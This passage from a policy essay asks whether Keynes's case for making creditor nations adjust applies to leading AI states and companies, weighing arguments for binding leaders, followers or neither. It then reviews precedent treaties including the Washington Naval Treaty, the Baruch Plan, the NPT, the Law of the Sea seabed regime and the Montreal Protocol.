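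European governments and Japan preferred to judge each case separately rather than let an indicator trigger penalties automatically. After oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, importing countries fell into deficit for reasons that the old reserve levels could not reflect. The talks ended without a binding rule. The United States had adopted much of Keynes's position once it was losing reserves itself, which supports the view that national interest had decided the matter in the 1940s.

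In October 2010 the US Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, made the next major proposal, which was simpler. Members of the G20, a group of large economies, would keep their current-account surpluses and deficits below a fixed share of national output. A country's current account records its trade with the rest of the world, investment income, and transfers such as aid. The limit under discussion was 4%, with possible exceptions for large exporters of raw materials.

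The rule set the same limit for surpluses and deficits, but the United States already met it with a deficit of about 3% of GDP, while Germany's surplus of more than 5% was over the limit. China, Germany and Japan opposed a numerical limit. The G20 settled for "indicative guidelines", which helped identify countries for further study but carried no penalty.

In 2011, the European Union adopted numerical thresholds for detecting economic imbalances, which allow larger surpluses than deficits. A country is flagged if its current account, averaged over three years, shows a deficit of more than 4% of national output or a surplus of more than 6%. The flag leads first to a review. Eurozone members can be fined up to 0.1% of national output, but only at a later, corrective stage.

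The European Commission began its first review of Germany's surplus in November 2013. It found an imbalance and recommended more investment, but it did not move Germany to the corrective stage of the procedure, even though the surplus passed 8% of GDP in 2015. Deficit countries in the eurozone faced much more pressure, mostly from outside the procedure. Whyman notes that several needed emergency loans, whose lenders demanded severe cuts in public spending. These countries could not devalue because they shared a currency with Germany.

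### The imbalances of 2025

The IMF still assesses creditors and debtors, but mostly it can only advise them. In the opening chapter of its *2026 External Sector Report*, which covers 30 large economies, Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026) find that global surpluses and deficits widened again in 2025. China's surplus grew by about $300 billion, the largest increase for any country in at least 25 years, and reached 0.6% of world output. The euro area had the second-largest surplus, at about 0.25%. The American deficit narrowed by $69 billion, according to the IMF's summary, but at 0.9% of world output it was still larger than those two surpluses combined.

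China produces roughly a sixth of world output and the United States roughly a quarter, so each country's imbalance is a little under 4% of its own output. Neither imbalance would have exceeded the limit that the United States proposed in 2010.

Allen and colleagues trace both imbalances mainly to domestic causes. Chinese households save heavily because the social safety net is weak, and investment has fallen since 2023, first in property and later in manufacturing and infrastructure. In the United States, large government deficits keep national saving low. This makes it hard to blame either country alone. China could spend more at home and the United States could borrow less, and either change would tend to reduce the other's imbalance. The IMF concludes that China, the United States and the euro area would get the best result by acting together. It adds that each would benefit from correcting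 its domestic problems even if the others did nothing, though acting alone could unsettle financial markets and slow growth.

The recent American tariffs also give some evidence on whether import restrictions make a surplus country adjust. Allen and colleagues find no clear relationship between trade barriers and overall current-account balances over the past four decades. In 2025 the United States imported less from China but more from other countries, while China's total surplus grew by a record amount. This fits the New Zealand objection of 1947. But the tariffs are not a full test of the scarce currency clause, because the clause would have let every IMF member restrict purchases from the same creditor at once, leaving it fewer other markets.

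Since the 1940s, governments that were in deficit, or expected to be, have usually been the ones to propose strong duties for creditors, and governments in surplus have rejected or weakened them. Creditors have sometimes adjusted anyway. West Germany raised the value of the mark in 1961 and again in 1969, partly to hold down inflation at home. China's surplus fell from about 10% of its national output in 2007 to less than 2% in 2011, helped by heavy investment at home and weak demand abroad.

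Some debtors also avoid adjusting. The United States has run a current-account deficit in almost every year since the early 1980s, and can finance it because foreigners want to hold dollars. The greatest pressure falls on countries that run out of money and cannot borrow more on acceptable terms. Running a surplus protects a country from that, and so does issuing a reserve currency. No international body has ever imposed a strong penalty on a creditor, so it is still unknown whether one would make a creditor adjust.

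## Does Keynes's argument apply to AI leaders?

Creditors' success in avoiding a duty to adjust does not show that Keynes was wrong to propose one. His case comes down to roughly five claims:

1. A creditor's surplus harms other countries.
2. Debtors cannot correct the problem alone at a tolerable cost.
3. The creditor loses little by helping.
4. An international body can measure each country's position.
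5. Creditors and debtors may change places, so both have reason to want a fair rule.

Keynes did not set out the claims this way, and the one about changing places comes more from later events than from his own writing. His argument applies to AI only as far as similar claims are true of the leading states and companies.

### Whether a lead harms those behind

In a speech to the House of Lords in May 1943, which appears in Hansard's *International Clearing Union*, Keynes argued that a country could cause unemployment abroad by hoarding what it earned there. If it neither bought foreign goods nor invested overseas, other countries lost the sales that its spending would have created. The arithmetic behind this is strict. If CA is a country's current-account balance, then for all n countries in the world

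CA₁ + CA₂ + … + CAₙ = 0

If one country's surplus grows by 100 million, the combined balance of all the others must fall by 100 million. Keynes therefore wanted to put pressure on any country whose imbalance would create for its neighbours "an equal but opposite want of balance". Skidelsky and Joshi (2010) use the same arithmetic in *Keynes, Global Imbalances, and International Monetary Reform, Today* to warn that countries cannot all grow by running export surpluses.

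AI capability has no such identity. When a leading company's model improves, nobody else's model gets worse. Followers may even gain, because they can rent the better model or learn from it. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that American leadership in AI benefits the rest of the world as well as the United States.

Some losses are relative, though. A better American model weakens China's military position even if Chinese models are no worse than before. Companies that cannot afford the best AI may lose customers to those that can. McBride and Thierer mention Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, who expects AI to increase inequality between countries. These harms are plausible, but no accounting rule determines their size or which countries bear them.

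The stronger case for harm concerns dangerous capabilities. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues that potentially dangerous capabilities create global externalities, meaning harms to people who had no part in the decision. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, gives the example of a biological weapon designed with a frontier model, which would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances. This harm could reach every country, including the leading one, whereas a creditor does not share its debtors' shortage of money.

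The harm also comes from what a company builds and releases, not from its being ahead. Two companies that were exactly level could create a great deal of danger, while a company five years ahead that had stopped training would add no new danger from training.

Keynes objected that creditors did too little with their money, whereas people who fear frontier AI think the leading companies are doing too much, too quickly. His argument therefore fits a duty to transfer resources better than a duty of restraint. The case for restraint is closer to the usual case for regulating pollution, which applies to a factory however rich its owner is.

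### Whether followers can manage alone

A debtor country under the gold standard could correct its deficit without help, but often only by putting many people out of work. Whether AI developers that are behind can solve their problem without help depends on whether that problem is falling behind or facing danger.

Catching up is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or 2% of US national output. That is roughly what Sweden's whole economy produces in a year. Abecassis and colleagues nevertheless argue that a partnership of "bridge powers", their term for capable states other than the United States and China, could build frontier models. Most of the training data is already public, and the partners could pool specialised data and bet on research directions that do not require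 matching American scale.

They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than those two. That count includes people who left for California years ago and may not want to return, which makes it weaker evidence. China's record is better evidence, because its companies have stayed within months of the frontier while the country has had about a seventh of the American computing power. A follower with a lot of money and talent can evidently get close without the leader's help, but most states have neither.

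A state cannot stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model, though it can reduce the damage by preparing its hospitals and securing its software. Ryan notes that many developing countries have weak cyber defences and health systems with little spare capacity, so they are poorly placed to do even that. In this respect, followers depend on leaders more than debtors depended on creditors, because a debtor at least controlled its own imports.

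States that are behind in AI can also make things worse for one another when each tries to help itself, as debtor countries did when they all cut their imports. If several states race to catch up, they add developers at the frontier and give the leading companies less reason to slow down. This increases the danger to all of them, even though each may be acting sensibly.

### What helping would cost

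In the same speech in the Lords, Keynes denied that the Clearing Union would make the United States "the milch cow of the world", since the Union would lend out only idle balances. He compared the creditor to a bank depositor, who does not think of himself as a philanthropist when the bank lends out his money.

The comparison works only for resources that are idle and that the owner can take back. Computing power is rarely idle. Companies would hardly be spending $670 billion on more of it if they had plenty to spare, so they would probably have used or sold any hour they lend to a foreign university. A company can take back access to a model on its own servers, but not a model or a training method that others already have. Safety research comes closest to what Keynes had in mind, because a company that shares a way of detecting dangerous requests still has it.

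A leader can lose far more through restraint. If American companies alone stopped for six months, the United States could lose most or all of its lead over China, which is estimated at three to eight months.

But Keynes also appealed to the creditor's self-interest, and this part of his argument carries over well. He told the Lords that a slump beginning with hoarding would eventually reach the creditor, so nobody had more to gain than the creditor from preventing one. A leading state's own citizens would likewise be among the victims of a disaster with frontier AI.

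Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, think a leading state would give up less than it supposes. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably race an opponent who starts at the beginning, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race. By this reasoning, the closer China gets, the more the United States gains from a truce, because it would be giving up a gamble it might lose. The analogy doesn't give a state that is far ahead a reason to agree to a truce. It also leaves out the companies, which race against domestic rivals as well as foreign ones and may want to continue after their governments have lost interest.

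*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI far more capable than humans, perhaps for decades. It accepts that the world would lose benefits and the United States would lose its lead, and argues that racing would be worse. This is a sounder basis for a duty of restraint than the idea that restraint sacrifices almost nothing, but the whole case then depends on how large the danger is.

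### Whether anyone can measure a lead

The Clearing Union would have known each country's position because it kept the accounts. Keynes called this an "automatic register of the size and whereabouts" of credits and debts. He expected the register by itself to create some pressure, since a country that hoarded bancor would be visibly at fault.

Under Keynes's plan, a country could not have hidden its bancor balance from the institution that recorded it. Nobody keeps a similar register for AI, and the size of the American lead depends heavily on the measure. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could also withhold a model's scores or delay publishing them.

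AI also lacks a natural target. A trade balance of zero is a meaningful goal, and Keynes could define an excessive balance as a share of a country's normal trade. It is hard to say how large a lead in AI would be normal, or why a four-month lead should be acceptable and an eight-month lead excessive.

A rule about activities avoids much of this difficulty. To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors need to know how much compute a company used, not how far ahead it is. McBride and Thierer doubt that even this monitoring is practical, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code, which companies and governments would refuse. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will probably need industrial sites too large to hide, and that countries need transparency only about the best models. They may be right about large training runs, but looking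 for large sites would not reveal improvements in training methods.

### Whether the parties will change places

The United States rejected Keynes's rule when it was a creditor but proposed a similar one when it was losing its reserves. Skidelsky (2017), in *Resurrecting creditor adjustment*, adds that Congress urged the IMF in the early 1970s to use the scarce currency clause against surplus countries. *Trump and the Ghost of Keynes* (2026) argues that China, as the surplus country, and the United States, as the deficit country, should share the adjustment.

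The positions reversed within about thirty years, but the possibility of a reversal did not persuade American negotiators in 1943, so this history is less encouraging than it seems. A government that accepts a rule for leaders gives up something certain in exchange for protection that a later government may never need.

AI leaders might have even less use for that protection. Goldstein and Salib describe races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. AI could be such a race if capable systems speed up economic growth or research, and those gains help build still better systems. They also describe the fear that the first country to build AI smarter than humans could dominate the others permanently. A creditor's position was never likely to become permanent in this way.

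If a lead can become permanent, the state that expects to win has little reason to insure itself against falling behind, and everyone else has an urgent reason to want a rule before that happens. If leads tend to be temporary, a rule should be easier to agree on but matters less. China's recent progress suggests the American lead has not been compounding so far, but a lead could still start to compound later, when AI does more of the research.

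### Arguments for binding the leaders

The best case for restraining AI leaders is that they are usually the first to build systems with new abilities, and so the first to create the risks that come with them. That case does not depend on the comparison with creditors. According to Ryan, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that independent testers examine every model above a compute threshold. Under his proposal, governments could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control, or of automated research that would speed up those dangers. The law would apply to Anthropic, which makes the proposal more credible. But a company that already tests its models heavily would also find the law easier to meet than some of its rivals would.

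A particular release by a careless follower may be more dangerous than one by a careful leader, even if the follower's model is older. But followers learn from leaders, so slowing the leaders tends to slow everyone. Goldstein and Salib report OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek made a compressed copy of an OpenAI model, though OpenAI published no evidence. Where followers do copy, a rule for followers delays only the spread of a dangerous ability, and it takes a rule for leaders to delay its arrival.

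Leading states and companies also have the greatest capacity to act, because they have the money, the specialists and direct access to the models. Most governments could not test a frontier model properly even if they had the legal power. Chatham House observes that the United States and China have an outsized influence on how AI develops and how governments regulate it. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain the industry when it hosts so many of the largest companies, and that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis. This is a good reason to expect leaders to refuse a duty, but it does not show that they shouldn't have one. Keynes, too, expected creditors to resent outside advice even more than debtors did.

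Ryan's main argument is about legitimacy. He thinks states will not reliably follow rules they had no part in shaping. Concluding that leaders must also accept restraint takes only a small further step, because followers with a real say in the rules would probably demand it. A government that has to forgo its own frontier models will want to know why American companies may continue building them.

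McBride and Thierer answer that governments cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, so authoritarian states would break the rules no matter how fair they were. They are probably right about governments determined to cheat. Legitimacy matters more for the many other states whose help an agreement would need, for instance by reporting chip sales or admitting inspectors.

### Arguments against binding the leaders

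McBride and Thierer see proposals for global rules partly as an attempt by other countries to hamstring the United States, which earned its position by investing early. Americans had a similar complaint in the 1940s, when, in Skidelsky and Joshi's words, the United States would not put its "hard earned" surpluses at the disposal of "profligate" debtors. The complaint has some force against a rule that applies to whoever is ahead, but much less against one that applies to whatever is dangerous. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Those tests burden companies that develop new aircraft more than companies that don't, but few people would call them a penalty for success.

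McBride and Thierer worry most that rivals would use any limit on American AI to catch up or overtake. Goldstein and Salib's answer is to bind both countries and have them share the results through a joint laboratory, with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the profits. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both states would get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would have reason to attack before the other pulled ahead. But this plan deliberately helps China catch up, on the view that a balance of power is safer than a contest for dominance. Someone who thinks Chinese parity would itself be a disaster has no reason to accept it.

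A lead could also be useful for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make its systems safe, while one only just ahead would have no room to slow down. A treaty that held back only the leader would shorten its lead without guaranteeing that anyone spent the lost time on safety.

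The leader might not use its lead for safety either. A lead provides time for safety work only if the companies pause, and each will hesitate to pause while its domestic rivals continue. The time is also short. A state with a four-month lead can pause for at most four months before the follower catches up, whereas an agreement that also restrained the follower could provide years. The objection is therefore strong against rules that bind only the leading state, but fairly weak against rules that bind everyone near the frontier.

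The objection about delaying AI's benefits is harder to answer. McBride and Thierer point to better health care and faster scientific research. Goldstein and Salib respond that two cooperating countries could still have the economic growth and the cures, since neither benefit requires one country to dominate the other. That is a fair defense of joint development, but not of a treaty that would stop frontier development altogether.

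Rough arithmetic illustrates the trade-off for a treaty of that kind. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay leads to six million more deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to reduce it by about 1.5 points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the figure for 20 years rises to over 7 points.

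These calculations count only people alive today, and including future generations would favour delay much more strongly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, as some experts believe. At that level, a short delay is easy to justify if it does any good. A delay of decades is justified only if it removes much of the risk, and it is uncertain whether a treaty could do that.

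### Restraining only the followers

Some people think the spread of powerful AI is the greater danger. They argue that a government can supervise a handful of leading companies, but nobody can supervise every state and company that might have the same technology a few years later. For them, the obvious policy is to let the leaders continue while keeping chips and models from others.

Amodei holds part of this view. Goldstein and Salib note that in early 2025 he called for the United States to further reduce China's access to advanced chips. According to Ryan, Amodei proposed in a 2026 essay that democracies form a coalition to share chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a more distant hope. At the international level he favours restraining only the followers, but he would still bind the leading companies through domestic law.

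Whether spread is the greater danger depends on how many developers there would be and how risky each one is. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the leading company's risk is 5% a year, because its systems are the most powerful, and each follower's is 1%. If these risks are independent, three followers have a combined risk of about 3%, which is less than the leader's, but nine have a combined risk of nearly 9%, which is more. The risks are not really independent, though. If the followers are running copies of the leader's model, or models trained on its outputs, they may share a flaw that the leader could have found before release.

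Ryan objects that the dangers Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the risks are, including outside the coalition. Goldstein and Salib argue that if China expected the United States to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, it might prefer to fight beforehand. A policy that restrains only followers could worsen the fear of such an advantage, because followers would know that the leader will continue while they are not allowed to.

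The worry about spread is still a good reason to include followers in an agreement. It is a reason to exempt leaders only if their work is reasonably safe, and Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing suggest that he does not assume this.

### Binding neither

McBride and Thierer come closest to rejecting duties for both the leading developers and those behind. They support dialogue on safety but think it would be "foolish" for the United States to accept formally binding limits, and do not believe a treaty would ever restrain authoritarian states. They also doubt that countries could agree on what safe or fair AI means, since people within a single country disagree about it. As an example of the difficulty, they note that China declined to sign even a nonbinding document on military AI.

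The disagreement over values is a better argument against broad agreements on ethics than against narrow agreements. Two governments with very different ideas of fairness could both want to prevent an engineered pandemic. McBride and Thierer think this danger is small, citing research which found that AI was unlikely to lead to new biological or other unconventional threats. But they wrote in January 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

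They also assumed that the United States had a clear lead to protect. A smaller lead strengthens their warning, because a rival can more easily overtake a country that restrains itself. But a smaller lead also weakens their alternative, because American leadership can hardly be what they call the key to global safety if China has similar models a few months later.

### Calls for a new Bretton Woods

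Several writers on AI who invoke Bretton Woods admire it as a time when a powerful country built lasting institutions, and do not have Keynes's rule for creditors in mind. The term "Bretton Woods" is flexible enough to allow this. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Is Bretton Woods?* (2024) finds that calls for a "new Bretton Woods moment" in economic policy reflect four attitudes to the original, which come from different understandings of its core features.

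NYU DRI's *America's AI Problem Isn't Technology—It's Thinking Too Transactionally* lists Bretton Woods with the Marshall Plan, NATO and the interstate highways as cases in which the United States created a system instead of pursuing individual deals. It argues that American AI policy should return to that approach. CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar* predicts that exports of the American "AI stack" (the chips, data centres, models and software that make up an AI service) will create a network of power and influence and eventually a new international order.

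GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025) uses the phrase "Bretton Woods for algorithms" for a more cooperative arrangement, with shared safety standards and transparent channels between leading economies, including the United States and China. The commentary draws on a lecture by Singapore's president, Tharman. In *An Era of Possibility* (2025), he proposed an international scientific body to monitor AI risks, modelled on the one for climate change. Such a body would give leading companies something to disclose, but would not require them to stop anything or share their computing power. Tharman was not optimistic about the conditions for it and described support for multilateral cooperation as the weakest in 80 years.

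The United States has meanwhile begun to build its own system. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes an American initiative, announced in December 2025, that offers allies access to American software and AI infrastructure in return for their contributions in chipmaking, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. A follower that joins becomes stronger but also more dependent on the United States.

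Such an order would be much closer to the Bretton Woods system White achieved than to the one Keynes wanted. The leading state would design the system around its own technology, as White designed the IMF around the dollar, and would decide how much to give. In some ways, the order would constrain the leader even less. The exchange Leicht describes places no limit on American models, whereas White's fund gave its other members votes and at least a clause they could use if dollars became scarce.

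## What happened when other treaties tried to bind the strongest parties?

The creditors' success at Bretton Woods may have been specific to money, or to American power in 1944. Six agreements on warships, atomic energy, nuclear weapons, seabed minerals, the ozone layer and the climate give some idea of when strong parties accept duties and on what terms. In each case, the leader is the state or group of states that had most of what the agreement limited or shared out, such as bombs, mining technology or greenhouse gas emissions.

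### The navies that scrapped their own ships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could barely afford. The American programme, begun in 1916, would probably have produced the world's strongest fleet within a few years. In November 1921, at the opening of a conference in Washington, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them under construction. He asked Britain and Japan to scrap 36 between them.

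The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 kept most of this plan. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, and no later ship could exceed 35,000 tons. As Finke points out, the treaty set numerical limits on technology nobody had developed yet, which makes it one of the closer precedents for a ceiling on training compute.

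Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. American negotiators also knew Tokyo would settle for 60%, because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams.

The leading naval powers gave up many ships but kept their rank, as leading AI developers would under a proportional cut in training compute. Britain accepted equality with the United States, which it would have struggled to prevent anyway, and the United States gave up a lead that Congress was reluctant to pay for.

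The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch. Cruisers were a greater problem. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers instead. Japan and Italy also built some well over the limit. A 1930 treaty capped total cruiser tonnage and gave Japan a somewhat better ratio.

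Many Japanese naval officers had resented their country's lower ratio from the start, and in the 1930s their government demanded equality. The other powers refused, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. It had held down the number of battleships for about 14 years before Japan, one of the countries behind the leaders, ended it.

### The monopolist's offer

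The United States had a much larger lead in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan adapted an earlier American report by experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), the text of his speech, proposes an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, control the world's uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other atomic activities.

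Other countries would have given up the chance to build their own bombs and let the authority survey their territory for uranium. The United States promised to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew, but only after "an adequate system for control" was working. Until then, the United States would hand over its facilities and information in stages.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his plan, all states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty coming into force (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Gromyko wanted to consider measures for ensuring compliance only after the ban was in place.

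Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what they wanted in the early stages and then stopped. Henry Wallace, a member of President Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium resources and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

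The American plan contained one safeguard for the weaker side. The authority would have spread its plants around the world, so if the agreement collapsed, several countries would have had one on their territory. But a country could also have seized a plant while the agreement was still in force, and Baruch estimated that it could then build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

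The negotiators argued even more about punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the atomic agreement. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto and leave penalties to each country's own laws. Wallace and other American critics thought the veto mattered very little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could no longer compromise.

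The commission voted ten to none for the American position on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). Time magazine counted 82 meetings over the 28 weeks before the vote. The proposal still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, and by early 1947 it was effectively dead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

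A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin was committed to building his own bomb from August 1945 and would not have accepted foreign inspectors. The Department of Energy history says that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. American support for the plan was also weak. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Because they overestimated the American lead, they saw little reason to improve the offer.

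### A deadline for some and good faith for others

Five countries already had the bomb when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop others from getting it. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That definition covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and excludes any country that first tested a device later.

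All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. They have 180 days to start negotiating these safeguards agreements and another 18 months to bring them into force. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help them develop it must do so.

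Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, which they had little wish to do anyway. Article VI also requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical target and requires no inspections, and the treaty's safeguards requirement does not apply to the five. It is therefore hard to say exactly when one of them has broken Article VI, whereas a country without nuclear weapons clearly breaks its promise if it builds a bomb.

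The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done fairly well at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. The treaty has 191 parties, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. The treaty is only part of the reason for this record, because American security guarantees and export controls also discouraged many countries.

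The record on nuclear disarmament is less clear. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026, of which the United States and Russia held almost 86%. Most of the reduction came after the Cold War ended, through agreements between those two countries and each country's own decisions. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which exclude those warheads, rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745, although some of the increase reflects a revised estimate for Russia.

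New START, the last of the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, though it mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and no negotiations have followed. On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The association calls this "woefully insufficient" because the same countries have held talks on nuclear matters since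 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

Agreement is difficult partly because a follower is catching up. The United States wants any new agreement to include China, which had about 620 warheads in January and is building more. China replies that the countries with the largest arsenals should go first. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, quote a Chinese official accusing the United States of trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. Each position is reasonable by itself, because freezing its arsenal now would leave China at a permanent disadvantage, while US limits that China did not accept might help it reach parity.

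The review conference that Flatoff and Kimball describe ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran also objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

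But the document would have required little of the five even if the conference had adopted it. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including a call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

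The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could have refused to renew it until the five recognized nuclear states did more to disarm. Instead they agreed to extend it indefinitely, and lost much of their bargaining power. They have kept complaining, but only North Korea has left. Most of them probably gain enough from knowing that their neighbours have no bombs to put up with the unfairness. A treaty can evidently last for decades while its strongest members do much less than the others think they should.

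### A treaty that asked leaders to equip a competitor

In the 1970s, companies, most of them Western, were developing ways to collect metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take everything. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there.

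The treaty required mining companies to transfer sites, technology and money. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of similar value, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the Authority chose which site to reserve, the company had good reason to make them equal. The company could also have to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. Under one payment option, the company would give the Authority 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. On metals worth $500 million a year, it would have paid $25 million annually at first and $60 million later.

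Developing countries had few duties beyond respecting the system. Member states would make the Enterprise an interest-free loan for half the cost of its first mine, and the largest economies would provide most of that loan.

President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Law of the Sea Convention. His government objected to the compulsory sale of technology and to limits on production. It also objected that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the International Seabed Authority's council, and that other members could later amend the mining rules without its consent. Britain and West Germany stayed out too. Companies would have financed and equipped a competitor that might then undercut them, a larger sacrifice than sharing revenue.

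The convention was due to come into force in November 1994 with hardly any rich members to pay for it. That July, governments voted 121 to none to adopt an agreement that rewrote Part XI. The agreement removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, the fixed payment rates and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It guaranteed a council seat to the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. It kept the two-site rule and the principle of sharing revenue, but the Authority would have to set new rates.

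Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. Developing countries had given up most of what they had won, largely to satisfy a country that still did not join. How much they lost is hard to judge, because nobody mined the deep seabed commercially over the next three decades and there was no revenue to share. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, including for the international seabed.

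### Leaders first, everyone later

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries, which made and used most CFCs, agreed to freeze their use at 1986 levels and then halve it by the late 1990s. Later amendments required these countries to stop almost entirely by 1996.

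The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low use of ozone-depleting chemicals ten more years to meet the same targets as other members. In the meantime, they could increase their use up to a limit per person. China and India thought this was not enough, because they would have had to pay for substitutes that Western companies controlled. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India soon joined the treaty. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion to the fund.

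The treaty penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and later stopped selling CFCs to them. The ban also extended to some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell, which made joining more attractive.

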